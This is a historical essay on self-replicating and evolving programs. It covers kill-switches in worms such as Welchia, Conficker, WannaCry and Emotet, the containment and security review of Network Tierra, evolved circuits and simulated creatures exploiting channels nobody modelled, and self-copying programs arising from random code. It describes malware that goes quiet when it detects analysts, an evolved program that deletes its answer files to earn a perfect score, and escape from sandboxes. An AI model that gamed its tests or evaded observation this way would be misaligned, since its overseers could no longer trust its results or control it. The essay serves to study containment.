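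The remaining objections were psychological. Users want to feel that they control their own machines, and most will never accept anything called a virus. Bontchev thought a designer could work around these objections.

The objection that replication is unnecessary seems especially damaging, because it applies even if nothing goes wrong. Ludwig had published a virus that encrypted infected disks to protect their owners' privacy. Bontchev found that it was practical to use only with automatic copying switched off. Cohen's maintenance programs did better on most counts, but they deleted files that each machine could have deleted on its own schedule. They also checked the invitation file's name but not who had put it there.

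Some programmers had written viruses to find and attack other viruses. Bontchev found that these failed ten of the twelve tests, and users treated them like any other infection.

He still thought that self-copying software could be acceptable if it met certain conditions. It would do nothing by default and would go to a machine only after the owner had invited it. It would be a self-contained worm that kept one copy on each machine and left other programs alone. The program and the machine would prove their identities to each other with digital signatures. Only the holder of a private key can make its signature, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The makers could then order every copy to update or terminate itself, and an administrator could do the same for the copies at one site. These orders had to be signed because an attacker could otherwise shut down a program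 that people depended on.

Bontchev's most successful example was antivirus software that updated itself across a company's network. When someone logged in, the server checked the PC's version of the software and offered to update it if it was old. Users who refused could not use the network. The software meets his conditions, but mainly because it barely replicates. The PCs do not need the copying code, so they receive something close to the "neutered" program that Ray recommended in the same year. Bontchev admitted that most people would not consider the software a virus.

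### Viruses without a recall order

The viruses of the 1980s and early 1990s had no such link to their authors. One of them, Den Zuk, searched infected disks for the Brain virus and replaced it with itself. A researcher in Iceland guessed that some odd characters in Den Zuk's code were an amateur radio call sign, and traced it to a man in Bandung, Indonesia, who readily admitted writing the virus. *Viruses Are Good for You* reports that six years after Den Zuk left Java, it was still spreading around the world. Identifying the author did not stop the spread, because he had no more control over the copies than anyone else.

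Spafford expected that even if people stopped writing viruses, the existing ones would keep spreading for many years from old disks and archives. Several hundred were already established by then.

Yet few viruses spread widely. White and colleagues monitored several hundred thousand PCs for six years and saw fewer than a tenth of the thousands of known viruses in real incidents. In the year to mid-1995, ten viruses caused more than two-thirds of all incidents, and most of the others appeared only once.

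Even a successful virus could fade away. Brain spread around the world in the late 1980s by infecting the floppy disks that most PCs then started from. It did not infect hard disks, so it lost its chances to spread as people bought PCs that started from a hard disk. Between 1990 and 1995 it appeared only once in the monitored population. White and colleagues concluded that such changes had affected how common viruses were worldwide more than antivirus software had, although the software worked very well within a single organisation. Spafford was right that nobody could recall a virus, but the machines it needed might disappear.

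After 2000, several authors of self-spreading programs built in ways of stopping or updating them. Four cases show how much difference this made.

### Welchia and the expiry date

On 11 August 2003, a worm called Blaster began to spread among Windows computers. A week later, another worm, Welchia (or Nachi), began spreading through the same security flaw. Welchia deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch, and searched for more machines to infect. It was the virus-hunting virus that Bontchev had warned against, on a much larger scale.

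Nobody has a reliable count of the machines the worm infected, but it flooded networks with traffic as it searched for new ones. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks and the internal network of the United States Navy and Marine Corps, which had tens of thousands of users. In September it interrupted the State Department's system for checking visa applicants. It may have done some of these organisations more harm than Blaster would have.

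Welchia's author gave the worm an expiry date: it would remove itself once a computer's clock showed the year 2004. Because the worm did not evolve, every copy kept this date, which seems to have ended most of the original worm's activity. But nobody could bring the date forward when the damage became clear, so administrators had to remove the worm themselves for 136 days, from 18 August 2003 until the new year. After that, some copies could survive on machines with the wrong date, and new versions with later expiry dates appeared in February 2004.

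### Conficker and the missing key

Conficker appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. Estimates of its peak range from several million infected computers to more than ten million. Every day, each copy generated a new list of internet addresses from the date and checked them for instructions. Its creators needed to register only one of these addresses to reach every copy.

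Microsoft and a group of security companies, researchers and internet registries, later known as the Conficker Working Group, worked out the lists too and registered the addresses first. The worm's authors responded in March 2009 with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day instead of 250, and the group had to enlist registries worldwide. The group largely cut the authors off from the older versions. It could also count the infected machines, because they now contacted addresses it had registered.

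The rescuers could not tell Conficker to stop, though, because it accepted only instructions signed with its creators' private key. Bontchev had recommended this protection to keep attackers from shutting down a useful worm, but here it kept the rescuers out. Even with the key, they would have faced his legal objection, because removing the worm would have meant changing millions of computers without their owners' permission.

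The programmers knew how to make a version expire. One they distributed in April 2009 deleted itself on 3 May but left an older version running on the same machines.

Conficker's creators eventually abandoned it, but it kept running. In 2015, researchers at Delft University of Technology found that nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, and that national clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference. If the peak was 8 million, the number of infected machines had halved every two years. At that rate, it would take another 40 years to get down to a single machine (a million is about 2²⁰, so it takes 20 halvings). The real decline need not be so regular, since old computers wear out, as they did for Brain. But the Delft researchers found that Conficker was disappearing even more slowly than Windows XP, the old operating system that many of the infected machines ran.

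### WannaCry and the unregistered address

WannaCry, which began to spread on 12 May 2017, encrypted people's files and demanded payment to restore them. Within days it had hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted roughly a third of the hospital trusts in England.

Each new copy first tried to contact a particular web address, and quit if it got an answer. Nobody had registered the address, so at first no copy got one. On the first afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old security researcher in England, noticed the address and registered it for about ten dollars. He hoped to track the infections, and learned only afterwards that registering it had stopped them.

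WannaCry's creators have never explained the check, but Hutchins guessed that they meant it to detect analysts. A virtual machine for studying malicious software often answers every request a program makes, even to addresses that don't exist, so an answer would have meant that someone was watching. If he was right, WannaCry was designed to play dead in a test, as the organisms in Ofria's experiment had evolved to do, and the check gave a stranger a kill-switch because registering the address made the whole internet look like the test.

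The switch was only partly external. Hutchins and his colleagues controlled the address and had to keep it working while attackers tried to knock it offline. But the switch also relied on code in each copy of the worm, which had to contact the address and stop if it received a response. On a network that blocked internet access, the worm received no response and continued to run. The switch also did not restore files that WannaCry had already encrypted.

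Within days people were circulating altered copies. Some contacted a different address, which researchers quickly registered too, and others skipped the check. In August 2018 a variant stopped production at several factories of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC. The security company Sophos reported in 2019 that it had found more than 12,000 variants. It examined about 2,700, which accounted for nearly all the infections it was detecting, and all of them bypassed the kill-switch.

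We would expect this from a stop that removes every ordinary copy and no resistant ones. After Hutchins registered the address, only copies without the check could spread easily. People had made the changes, so Spafford could still say that the worm had not evolved by itself, but selection between the variants worked as it would have if the worm had.

Luck limited the damage, because the part that encrypted files was broken in all the variants that Sophos examined. A machine with a broken copy even had some protection from working ones, since WannaCry skipped machines that were already infected. Spafford had described antivirus programs that did this deliberately, by putting a virus's own mark on clean machines so that the virus would treat them as infected. The Morris worm's author may have feared the same trick.

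### Emotet and the police update

Emotet, which first appeared in 2014, spread mainly through emails sent from infected computers. Its operators sold other criminals access to the machines. The United States Department of Justice estimated that it infected more than 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021. The copies regularly contacted the operators' servers for instructions and updates, so whoever controlled those servers could recall Emotet.

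On 27 January 2021 Europol announced that police forces from eight countries had taken over Emotet's network of several hundred servers. The police then used the usual channel to send the infected machines an update that made them report only to police-controlled servers and removed Emotet on 25 April. The delay of almost three months gave the owners some time to find out what else was on their machines.

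They had reason to look, because the update did not remove any other malicious software that Emotet had let in. The German police, who produced the update, also faced the question Bontchev raised about altering other people's data, because they changed software on private computers, many of them in other countries, without asking each owner. Most owners would probably have agreed, but the same channel could have delivered any other software.

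Emotet is the clearest exception to Spafford's claim because of how its operators made money. They sold access to infected machines, so they maintained a channel for controlling them, which the police could seize. A program that spreads without receiving commands, as Den Zuk did, has no such channel. Conficker had one, but defenders could do little with it without the key.

In November 2021 Emotet began to spread again. TrickBot, another criminal network, was installing a new version on machines it had already infected. The police had removed the old copies, but some people who could make new ones were evidently still at work.

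## 1994–2001: Network Tierra and the security review of an Internet experiment

Tierra's organisms originally had no way to reach a network. In 1993 Ray took leave from the University of Delaware and joined ATR, a laboratory near Kyoto supported by Japan's telecommunications industry. There he planned a version of Tierra that would run on thousands of volunteers' computers, with organisms moving between them over the Internet.

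### Why one computer was not enough

Ray admits in *Evolution of Complexity* that evolution in the original Tierra, however rich, always eventually stopped for good. Ray (1995), in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, attributes this to the simplicity of a single computer. On one machine, a program of 20 to 60 bytes that only copies itself will beat a much more complex one, because the longer program takes longer to copy and gains nothing from its extra code.

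Ray wanted a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of evolution more than 500 million years ago that produced most of the major groups of animals. He thought this required a large, varied environment made of partly isolated habitats. In *Virtual Evolution* (1994), Slack reported Ray's estimate that a single computer complex enough would cost $300 million.

Volunteers' machines would be free, and the differences between them would be useful. Tierra would run in the background on whatever processor time each owner left over, so an organism that could find idle machines would copy itself faster than one that could not. That advantage might finally justify longer programs. Ray imagined organisms migrating around the planet to stay on its night side.

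Ray expected the most obvious product to be software agents that could find their way around networks. As he had recommended in 1994, breeders would neuter the finished programs so that they could not copy themselves, and run them without mutation. He also suggested making the programs faster by translating them into code that real computers could execute directly. This would remove the interpreter that had confined their ancestors. A neutered program should not need the interpreter to prevent copying, but without it, nothing would limit what else the program could do on a customer's machine.

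### A network inside the network

Volunteers would have to download and install Tierra themselves. The program did not copy itself, mutate or move, so it avoided most of the objections that Bontchev had collected against useful viruses. Only the organisms moved, and when one executed a network instruction, the local installation interpreted it and passed the information to another installation. Ray called the resulting network a virtual sub-net. The interpreter, which did not evolve, still confined the organisms on each machine and now also carried their messages.

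An organism still had to name a destination. The *Network Tierra FAQ* explains that Tierra converted whatever address an organism suggested into the closest address of a participating machine, meaning the one that differed in the fewest bits. Suppose addresses had four bits and the participants were 1001, 0010 and 0100. An organism that suggested 1011 would reach 1001, because 1011 differs from it in one bit, from 0010 in two and from 0100 in all four. No mutation could produce an address outside the network, just as no mutation could produce an invalid instruction in the original Tierra. Operators of language-model agents sometimes use a stricter rule and refuse any address not on an approved list.

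Containment then depended on the list of participating machines. Each installation started with a file of known participants, but it also added any machine that sent it a message. An outsider could therefore add a machine to the network, even though the organisms couldn't leave it on their own.

*Containment* also says that the organisms "will not be able to sense the presence of real machines". This was hard to reconcile with the purpose of the experiment, since an instruction called tping let an organism find out how fast Tierra was running on another machine, how many organisms lived there and which operating system the machine used. The organisms could sense real machines, though only through numbers that Tierra supplied.

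Ray didn't know how much traffic Network Tierra would cause. He promised hard limits on each organism's communication, so that a mutant could not flood the network. If total traffic was still too high, he would charge organisms for network use so that they would evolve to use it less.

Anyone could stop Tierra on their own machine, which would be a catastrophe only for the organisms there. *Containment* mentions no way to stop every installation at once. Repairing the software would also be difficult, because volunteers would probably tire of reinstalling it after every change. Ray thought the designers should ideally have accounts on the volunteers' machines and install the changes themselves. That would have given a few people access to thousands of computers, which seems a more serious risk to the owners than the organisms were.

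### Messages that are "just data"

To reassure people, Ray compared Tierra with a mail program. Nobody controls the people who write email, and some of them are malicious, but he argued that their messages cause no trouble on the network because they are "just data". In his view, Tierra's organisms were equally uncontrolled, but the program that carried their messages would be as well behaved as a mail program.

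This is correct for a message in transit, but its safety on arrival depends on what the receiving program does with it. A simple mail program displays the message, whereas a Tierra installation ran it, because organisms had to be executed to evolve. A better comparison would have been an e-mail with an attached program that the recipient always runs, but only inside a virtual machine. The virtual machine provides the protection, regardless of whether the message is called data.

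Even mail programs had been a security risk. The Morris worm spread in 1988 partly through a widely used mail program that, in its debugging mode, carried out commands contained in a message.

The Melissa virus of 1999, which needed no flaw of that kind, travelled in a word-processor document attached to an e-mail. The document contained a macro, a small program of a type meant to automate editing. If a recipient opened the document and let the macro run, it mailed the document to the first 50 entries in the recipient's address book. Melissa could therefore keep spreading if more than one recipient in 50 ran the macro, ignoring people who received it twice. Ackley (2000), in *Real artificial life*, cites more than 80,000 reported infections in under two weeks. Melissa carried no destructive code, but the copies alone clogged networks and disabled servers.

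The mail system had carried Melissa as data, as Ray described, but the word processor then executed part of it. Ackley complained that software companies were competing to find new ways to put code inside data, so a sender could no longer tell which messages a recipient's computer would run. Ray had better grounds for confidence than a designer of mail software, because only Tierra installations were meant to receive organisms and he knew how those installations would treat them, but he still had to show that they worked as designed.

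### Shimomura's review

Sun Microsystems hired Tsutomu Shimomura, a security expert famous for tracking down the hacker Kevin Mitnick, to review Network Tierra. In 1995 he led the security discussion at a workshop on Tierra. The ten other participants included Ofria and Brown, two of Avida's builders.

*Containment* calls Shimomura independent. Sun was also offering the project technical help, though a computer company had its own good reasons not to support something dangerous. A bigger problem is that the account of Shimomura's opinions comes from Ray, who drafted the workshop's report. Ray lists eight participants who commented on the draft. The only participants he leaves out are Shimomura and Julia Menapace, who came with Shimomura and listed security among her subjects.

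Shimomura knew Tierra only in outline, and began by separating three things that people tend to run together:

- Policy is what the owners of a system want it to allow and forbid.
- Design is what they think the system does, judging by its plan and its code.
- Assurance is evidence of what it really does, mostly from testing, because proving that a program behaves as intended is often very hard.

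One policy for Network Tierra was that organisms should reach only participating machines. The design was meant to enforce this by converting addresses. Assurance would have meant testing whether any instruction, message or fault let an organism reach a non-participating machine.

Shimomura worried mainly that people would misuse the network. A large Tierra network would be a general-purpose computer, perhaps the largest in the world, and outsiders might want to use it, for example to break codes. An intruder could write an organism that did the calculation as well as copying itself, then release it into the network to multiply.

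Ray replied that domesticated organisms do not survive in the wild. The calculation would use processor time, so selection would either eliminate the intruder's organisms or remove the calculation from them. Some participants thought a talented programmer could write an organism that competed well and kept calculating long enough.

A rough estimate suggests that both sides were partly right. Suppose an intruder's organisms have taken over a machine, and running the intruder's calculation reduces their offspring by a tenth. If mutants that have lost the calculation start as one organism in a thousand, they will make up half the population after about 66 generations. In a week-long test in June 1996, four machines went through between about 2,600 and 5,200 generations each. At that pace, the mutants would reach half the population in two to four and a half hours. Ray was probably right that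 an intruder could not keep the network for long, but a few hours on thousands of computers might have been enough to break a code.

Ray then pointed out a way around his own argument. An intruder could set up fake installations and keep flooding the network with new organisms faster than selection removed them. Everyone agreed that this could at least keep such organisms in the network. They discussed tools to recognise a flood, but thought a single introduction would be much harder to detect. One idea was to watch for the messages an intruder would need to collect the results. This is sensible because those messages have to leave the network however well the organism hides.

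Shimomura's other specific concern was that tping could reveal roughly when somebody was using a machine, because Tierra used only spare processor time and ran more slowly when the machine was busy. The participants decided that Tierra's documentation should describe both this leak and the risk of hijacking, so that volunteers could choose whether to accept them.

The leak became worse at the end of 1996, when Ray's team made Tierra stop for 20 minutes whenever somebody touched the keyboard or mouse. This was considerate to users, but it made a reported speed of zero good evidence that a person was at the machine. Ray used the speeds this way to identify machines whose users typed rarely, on and off, or nearly all the time. Two users had already asked his team to remove Tierra from their machines, which suggests that the people who offered computers to the project did not always have the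 agreement of the people who worked on them.

### Was escape a realistic possibility?

Most people who worried about Network Tierra feared that the organisms would escape onto the Internet. The workshop unanimously dismissed this concern on the grounds that the organisms were securely confined to virtual machines in a virtual network.

In Shimomura's terms, that is an argument from design. The workshop was also meant to provide some assurance. Ray (1995), in *A network experiment*, says he had asked institutions for computers mainly so that Shimomura would have a running network to probe. Seven institutions offered 130 machines, but Shimomura did not want to probe the network during the workshop, so the participants reached their verdict without that test. Someone did attack the system within a year. Ray (1996), in *Second Tierra Workshop Report*, lists "Manor Askenazi's efforts to subvert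 Tierra" among the topics.

The network version was also far from finished in 1995. Ray wrote its first ancestor only in the spring of 1996. In May it ran on four machines for five days with mutation switched off. When he started another test on 27 May with mutation on, the system quickly crashed with segmentation violations, which occur when the operating system stops a program from using memory it isn't allowed to use. Mutants had used the new instructions in ways nobody had tried, and several of the instructions turned out to be faulty. Fixing them took about two weeks.

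These crashes were far from an escape. To escape, an organism would have had to exploit such a fault without crashing Tierra, place working code for the real processor outside the soup, and have that code copy itself. Selection would have helped only if the intermediate steps also produced more offspring. The operating system's memory protection was a second barrier, and it evidently worked. Ray reported no escape in the tests that followed. The workshop was therefore probably right that an escape was very unlikely, but it was wrong to treat secure confinement as already established, since the first run with mutation had taken Tierra outside its permitted memory.

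### What happened on the network

Network traffic caused much more trouble than escape. In the first tests, more than 90 per cent of migrating organisms were lost, even on a local network, so the population quickly evolved to stop migrating. To make migration worthwhile, Ray added a function called Apocalypse at Askenazi's suggestion, which periodically killed every organism on one machine. Organisms from other machines usually repopulated it almost at once, though it once took about an hour.

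Apocalypse was meant to eliminate lineages that never left their machine. Anyone who tried to remove an evolving program from a network by cleaning one computer at a time would accidentally apply the same selection and favour copies that spread. With only four machines, Ray worried that several Apocalypses might happen close together and wipe out the whole population. An operator who wants to end a population therefore has reason to clean all the machines at the same time.

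Organisms also flooded the network with tping requests. The ancestor checked whether its information about a machine was recent by halving the information's age in seconds several times, rounding down. If the result was zero, the information was fresh enough. With ten halvings, for example, it would accept anything less than 1,024 seconds old. A mutation that removed one halving would cut the limit to 512 seconds, so the organism would request new information more often. Early in evolution, requests rose 100- to 1,000-fold.

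Ray responded with the charge he had proposed. Each request now used ten units of processor time instead of one, and an organism that sent another request before reading the last reply died. The system also began to collect the information automatically, so the ancestor no longer needed to check its age. But bursts of requests continued, partly for a reason that charging could not fix. A programming error could stop a machine from receiving anything. The next Apocalypse on that machine killed its organisms and filled the memory with random code, and no immigrants could arrive to replace the code. Roughly one in 64 of the random instructions was a tping request. One such machine sent bursts of requests for more than 23 hours, until it had received nothing from the other machines for a day and dropped them from its list.

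Penalizing requests reduces traffic because the heaviest users leave fewer descendants. The penalty could not stop requests from random code that didn't reproduce. Ray's team finally removed the tping instruction, which stopped these requests from both organisms and random code. Organisms could still read the information that Tierra collected for them.

Ray also suspected that some organisms had evolved to evade the reaper by constantly moving between machines. Each machine had its own reaper queue, so an organism that left in its first turn would never reach the top. To test the idea, he wrote a 16-byte program that only jumped to a random machine, and put 100 copies on each of four machines. The extra traffic disappeared in less than ten minutes. Because these programs did not reproduce, the test suggests that travelling alone did not protect an organism, but it is weak evidence about organisms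 that copied themselves before each jump.

From December 1996 to mid-February 1997, tests ran on about 140 machines in Japan, the United States and Europe. On 14 February somebody complained that Tierra was causing storms of traffic, and Ray's team went back to testing inside ATR. International tests resumed that spring, one of them on 156 machines. At the end of August, a full-scale test overloaded the connections of sites with little bandwidth. At other sites, Tierra accounted for as much as half of all traffic in and out. This time normal activity caused the problem rather than bursts, so the team planned a server at each site to measure and limit all the traffic Tierra sent or received.

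### What evolved, and what remained unfinished

*Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* (Ray and Hart, 1999) describes a seed organism with ten "cells", separate threads running different parts of the same code. Two cells copied the genome, and eight gathered information about other machines. The ancestors Ray used in late 1996 had only one sensory cell, and evolution soon discarded it because organisms that sent their offspring to random machines did better. In January 1997 he gave the ancestor eight so it could compare more machines, but evolution discarded those too. This supports what Ray had told Shimomura about useless calculations, since within days selection removed a function he had carefully written into the ancestor.

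Software errors caused part of the problem. One let every organism see only about the first 15 machines on the list, even when the network had 150. After Joseph Hart fixed this and other errors in November 1997, the sensory cells survived prolonged evolution for the first time, in a test on 60 machines, all inside ATR. In later experiments the sensory tissue split into two types that did different tasks, raising the number of cell types from two to three. Ray called this the first sign of the kind of complexity he wanted. He also admitted that digital evolution had achieved very little so far, and that no digital organism had ever contained more than several thousand bits of genetic information.

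In *Tierra Tutorial*, Ray and Hart (1999) write that they had not released the network version to the public because bandwidth was short and they needed to control which machines could join during testing. Fake installations would have exploited a lack of such control. They hoped to solve both problems by the summer of 2000. According to *Welcome to the Tierra home page*, version 6.02, which included the network software, came out on 26 March 2004, but the permanent reserve on thousands of machines was never established. Ray and Hart did not say why the project ended. Bandwidth and the control of entry are the most likely practical reasons, though the modest biological results probably contributed.

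### Ackley's alternative

David Ackley, a computer scientist at the University of New Mexico, thought that software should run on the open network and defend its own boundary. His group began building ccr in the early 1990s, and he introduced it to artificial-life researchers in 1996. Each copy, called a world, could run alone or communicate with other worlds. People used it as a chat system with graphics. It did not mutate or spread by itself, although Ackley called its source code a genome.

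Ackley began his argument in 2000 with the history of computers. Large shared machines had passwords, protected memory and administrators. The designers of the personal computer left these out because they expected it to have only one user, but people later connected their personal computers to each other. Ackley compared the security products of his day to a plastic bubble around a patient with no immune system. He also thought complete isolation was no solution, because a program that accepts no information from outside misses warnings too.

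A ccr world extended trust to other worlds in stages. At first it read no message longer than 128 bytes, which was enough to exchange version numbers and set up encryption, and it cut off any unknown world that sent a longer one. If this stage succeeded, the limit rose to 1 kilobyte, and then to 100 kilobytes after a full exchange of greetings. Even a trusted world could deliver only about 2 kilobytes a second by default, and could cause only a fixed amount of processing. If it exceeded either limit, the receiver stopped reading for a while.

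Ackley tested these limits by having one world send another about 50 messages a second, each of 10 kilobytes, or 250 times the default rate. With the limits disabled, the receiving world nearly exhausted its machine's memory in about 15 minutes and almost stopped working. With the limits on, it grew by less than 10 megabytes and ran at its normal speed, while the unread messages piled up in the sender's memory.

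Ray's charge on senders depended on their evolving to send less. Ackley's limits on quantity worked at the receiver, so they applied equally to an evolved organism, a malicious person and random code. They also helped against a sender that had passed every check, since a trusted program can still contain errors. But a short message could still do harm, so ccr also restricted the operations other worlds could request.

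The test involved only one attacker, and the limits applied to each sender separately. A thousand attackers who each stayed within the default limit could together deliver 2 megabytes a second, four times the rate of the flood that overwhelmed the unprotected world. Encryption made it harder to pose as a legitimate world, but anyone running a receiver that accepts unknown senders still has to decide how many to accept.

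## 1996–2024: tests of the assumptions behind containment

Ray's case for Tierra and its network version assumed that an evolving program can interact only with the environment its designer gave it. He also thought ordinary machine code was probably too brittle for programs to evolve in. From 1996, several researchers tested these assumptions, mostly while working on something else.

### Thompson's circuit

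Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex wanted to see what evolution would do with real electronics if nobody imposed the usual rules of circuit design. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes his experiment on a chip that a computer can rewire by loading new settings. The chip had 4,096 cells, each able to perform a simple logical operation and connect to its four neighbours. Thompson used a corner of 100 cells, whose settings totalled 1,800 bits.

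The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and at zero for the other. A clock would have made this trivial, but Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell passes a signal in less than five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

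An ordinary evolutionary algorithm on a PC kept a population of 50 configurations. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored it by how much its average output differed between the two tones. At five seconds per test, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. No circuit in the first generation could do the task. By generation 3,500 the best circuit worked apart from rare spikes in its output, which disappeared at around generation 4,100.

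Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed. A program fixed the outputs of randomly chosen cells at constant values and kept each change that did no harm. By Thompson's count, the circuit still worked with only 32 cells. Some cells mattered even though no chain of connections led from them to the output, and fixing the output of one of these cells badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic fields, but he did not establish which.

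The chip's designers intended each cell to output only 0 or 1. But the transistors can also take intermediate values, and the evolving circuits could use these because there was no clock to make the cells wait for the transistors to settle.

Thompson's circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree range it had experienced while evolving. It began to make mistakes when he warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the windows. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. He expected that a different chip might cause more trouble, but he did not try one in this experiment. Lehman and colleagues slightly exaggerate when they write that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and exploited quirks of that particular chip.

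### The evolved radio

Paul Layzell built a circuit board with programmable switches that could connect transistors in any combination. *The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes his attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. He set a target frequency of 25 kHz and supplied ten transistors, but none of the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the timing.

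Half of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but when Layzell examined them with an oscilloscope, he found that they were picking up and amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs rather than oscillating stably.

Layzell's scoring had encouraged the circuits to amplify outside signals instead of oscillating. Transistors rarely oscillate by chance, so to get evolution started he had rewarded any strong output, even noise, which favoured amplifiers. His equipment also sampled the output for only two milliseconds, during which a signal from a PC could be steady enough to pass for oscillation. The circuits used the circuit board's metal tracks, joined to an open switch, as an aerial. Holding a hand near one of these circuits raised its output voltage.

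Other circuits depended on nearby laboratory equipment. Some worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, even though the power supply was high-quality and heavily filtered. When Layzell simulated an oscillator, including all the stray capacitance he expected in the real one, it did not oscillate. The real circuit evidently relied on something he had left out of the model.

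### Exploited simulator errors

Simulated organisms can evolve to exploit programming errors in their world. Lehman and colleagues describe how Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks and rewarded them for swimming. His simulator calculated their motion in short steps, using an approximation that was accurate enough at ordinary speeds. During fast movements the errors accumulated and added energy to the simulation. Creatures evolved that twitched small body parts very quickly and used this energy to swim at high speed.

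Nick Cheney evolved soft robots in a simulator that set the length of its time steps by the number of cells in a robot's body, with longer steps for smaller bodies. Robots evolved with only a few cells, and the steps became so long that their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out, which gave the robots free energy to vibrate across the floor. Cheney's team had to raise the minimum body size, change how the simulator set its time steps, and make contact with the ground absorb more energy.

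In two other cases, evolved programs did damage outside the world in which they were supposed to act. The first was in a 1997 class tournament at the University of Texas at Austin, where students' programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One student had evolved a player that won many games by choosing a square an enormous distance away. Its opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed. The coordinates of a move were enough to crash these programs, although Ray had argued that messages between machines were harmless because they were "just data". Ackley's limits on message size would not have helped, since the messages were tiny.

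The second case comes from research on repairing faulty programs automatically. The experimenters scored each evolved program by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files. With nothing left to compare, the test gave every program a perfect score. The programs evidently had permission to delete real files, so this required no fault in a boundary.

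### Why an interpreted program has fewer channels

These cases show that selection can exploit a channel nobody modelled if using it improves the score, but none of the systems escaped in the sense that worried Ray. The laboratory influenced Thompson's and Layzell's circuits, but the circuits did not spread there and contained no copying code. Sims's and Cheney's creatures gained speed inside a simulation, but this gave them no access to the host machine's memory.

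Bird and Layzell argue that this kind of discovery is practically impossible in a simulation, because its programmer must specify in advance how each part of the environment can affect an organism. They were explaining why simulations are poor at evolving new senses, but the same limitation makes an interpreter good at containment. A Tierran organism warms the host's processor and makes it give off faint radio waves, as any running program does. But no Tierran instruction measures temperature or receives radio signals, so neither can influence which organisms reproduce. The host's processor adds further protection because its circuits restore every signal to a clean 0 or 1 and wait for a clock, so small disturbances do not normally change a result.

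This argument needs a correction, because Sims's and Cheney's creatures show that a simulator can allow interactions its programmer never intended, even though its code fixes every possible interaction in advance. An interpreted program therefore has a limited number of channels, but the interpreter's programmer may not know them all. This is Shimomura's distinction between design and assurance, and it is a reason to keep interpreters small. Tierra's original 32 instructions, none of which involve real physics, are much easier to check than a simulator full of approximations. Every instruction that reports something about the real world also adds a channel, as tping did in Tierra's network version.

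### The argument about evolving malware

Ray, Farmer and Spafford had disagreed about whether a computer virus could ever evolve on its own, but none of them had measured how fragile machine code is. Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami gave figures for this fragility in *Darwin Inside the Machines* (2011). They first presented the argument at a computer-virus conference in 2008. Adami had helped build Avida, and Ször worked for the antivirus company Symantec.

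Existing computer viruses, even polymorphic ones, varied only in how their code looked, so a defence that recognised their behaviour could remove every copy equally well. A virus could evolve only if some of its copies behaved differently and still worked.

In the languages that artificial-life researchers design, the chance that a mutated program still works is between several per cent and several tens of per cent. Code for the x86 processors in ordinary PCs is more brittle, tolerating mutations in only a fraction of a per cent of its length. According to Iliopoulos and colleagues, evolution works best when 10 to 40 per cent of mutations are neutral, meaning neither helpful nor harmful.

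Neutral mutations matter because a useful new ability often takes several changes, and the program has to survive each of them. If one mutation in five leaves a program working, it will survive three in a row about once in 125 attempts, compared with once in eight million if only one mutation in 200 does.

Iliopoulos and colleagues concluded that random changes to machine code could not produce an evolving virus. They thought one was feasible if its variation came from pieces of code that already worked, and they disagreed with Spafford that it would have to be enormous. They knew of some failed attempts but no successful ones. In 2011 a hobbyist reported an evolving program on an ordinary operating system, though he acknowledged in *Taking the redpill* that natural selection was nearly absent from his experiment.

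A large population can partly make up for fragile code, so the figures do not quite support the conclusion that brittleness would prevent evolution. If a virus has a million copies, one in ten carries a random mutation, and one mutation in 200 leaves the virus working, there will be 500 working variants, though few or none of them would be improvements.

Real computer viruses have also survived random damage. Iliopoulos and colleagues mention an error in Microsoft Word that corrupted macro viruses, which spread in documents, creating thousands of variants. Many could still copy themselves because the interpreter that ran the macros often skipped the damaged parts. Tierra's interpreter tolerates errors in a somewhat similar way.

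Iliopoulos and colleagues were probably too pessimistic, however, about how fast a computer virus could evolve. They note that one strain of bacteria needed about 31,500 generations in the laboratory to evolve a complex new ability, and they expected a virus to reach that number within weeks. To reach it in four weeks, a virus would need a new generation every 77 seconds. If it doubled each time, it would fill a million machines in 20 generations. After that it could keep reproducing only by copying itself again on machines it had already infected, or by returning to ones that somebody had cleaned but not protected.

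### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both start from an ancestor that a person wrote. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues asked whether self-copying programs would appear if nobody supplied one. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), John Koza had already found self-copying programs in the language Lisp by random search, and then evolved them further.

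Most of the new experiments used BFF, an adaptation of a deliberately minimal programming language. A BFF program is a string of 64 bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, so a random program contains two or three instructions on average. Nearly all the other values do nothing. Some instructions copy a byte from one place to another, and a program can overwrite its own code.

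The experiment starts with 131,072 random programs. In each round, or epoch, the software joins programs into random pairs, runs each pair as a single 128-byte program, then splits it and returns both halves to the population. It stops any pair that runs too long. Random mutations also change bytes at a low rate. Nothing scores the programs or rewards copying, but if the first program in a pair copies itself over the second, two copies go back into the population.

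In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected these takeovers by compressing the whole population, since many copies of one program compress far better than random bytes. One of the programs they examined copied itself backwards, but the copy was identical to the original because its code was the same in both directions.

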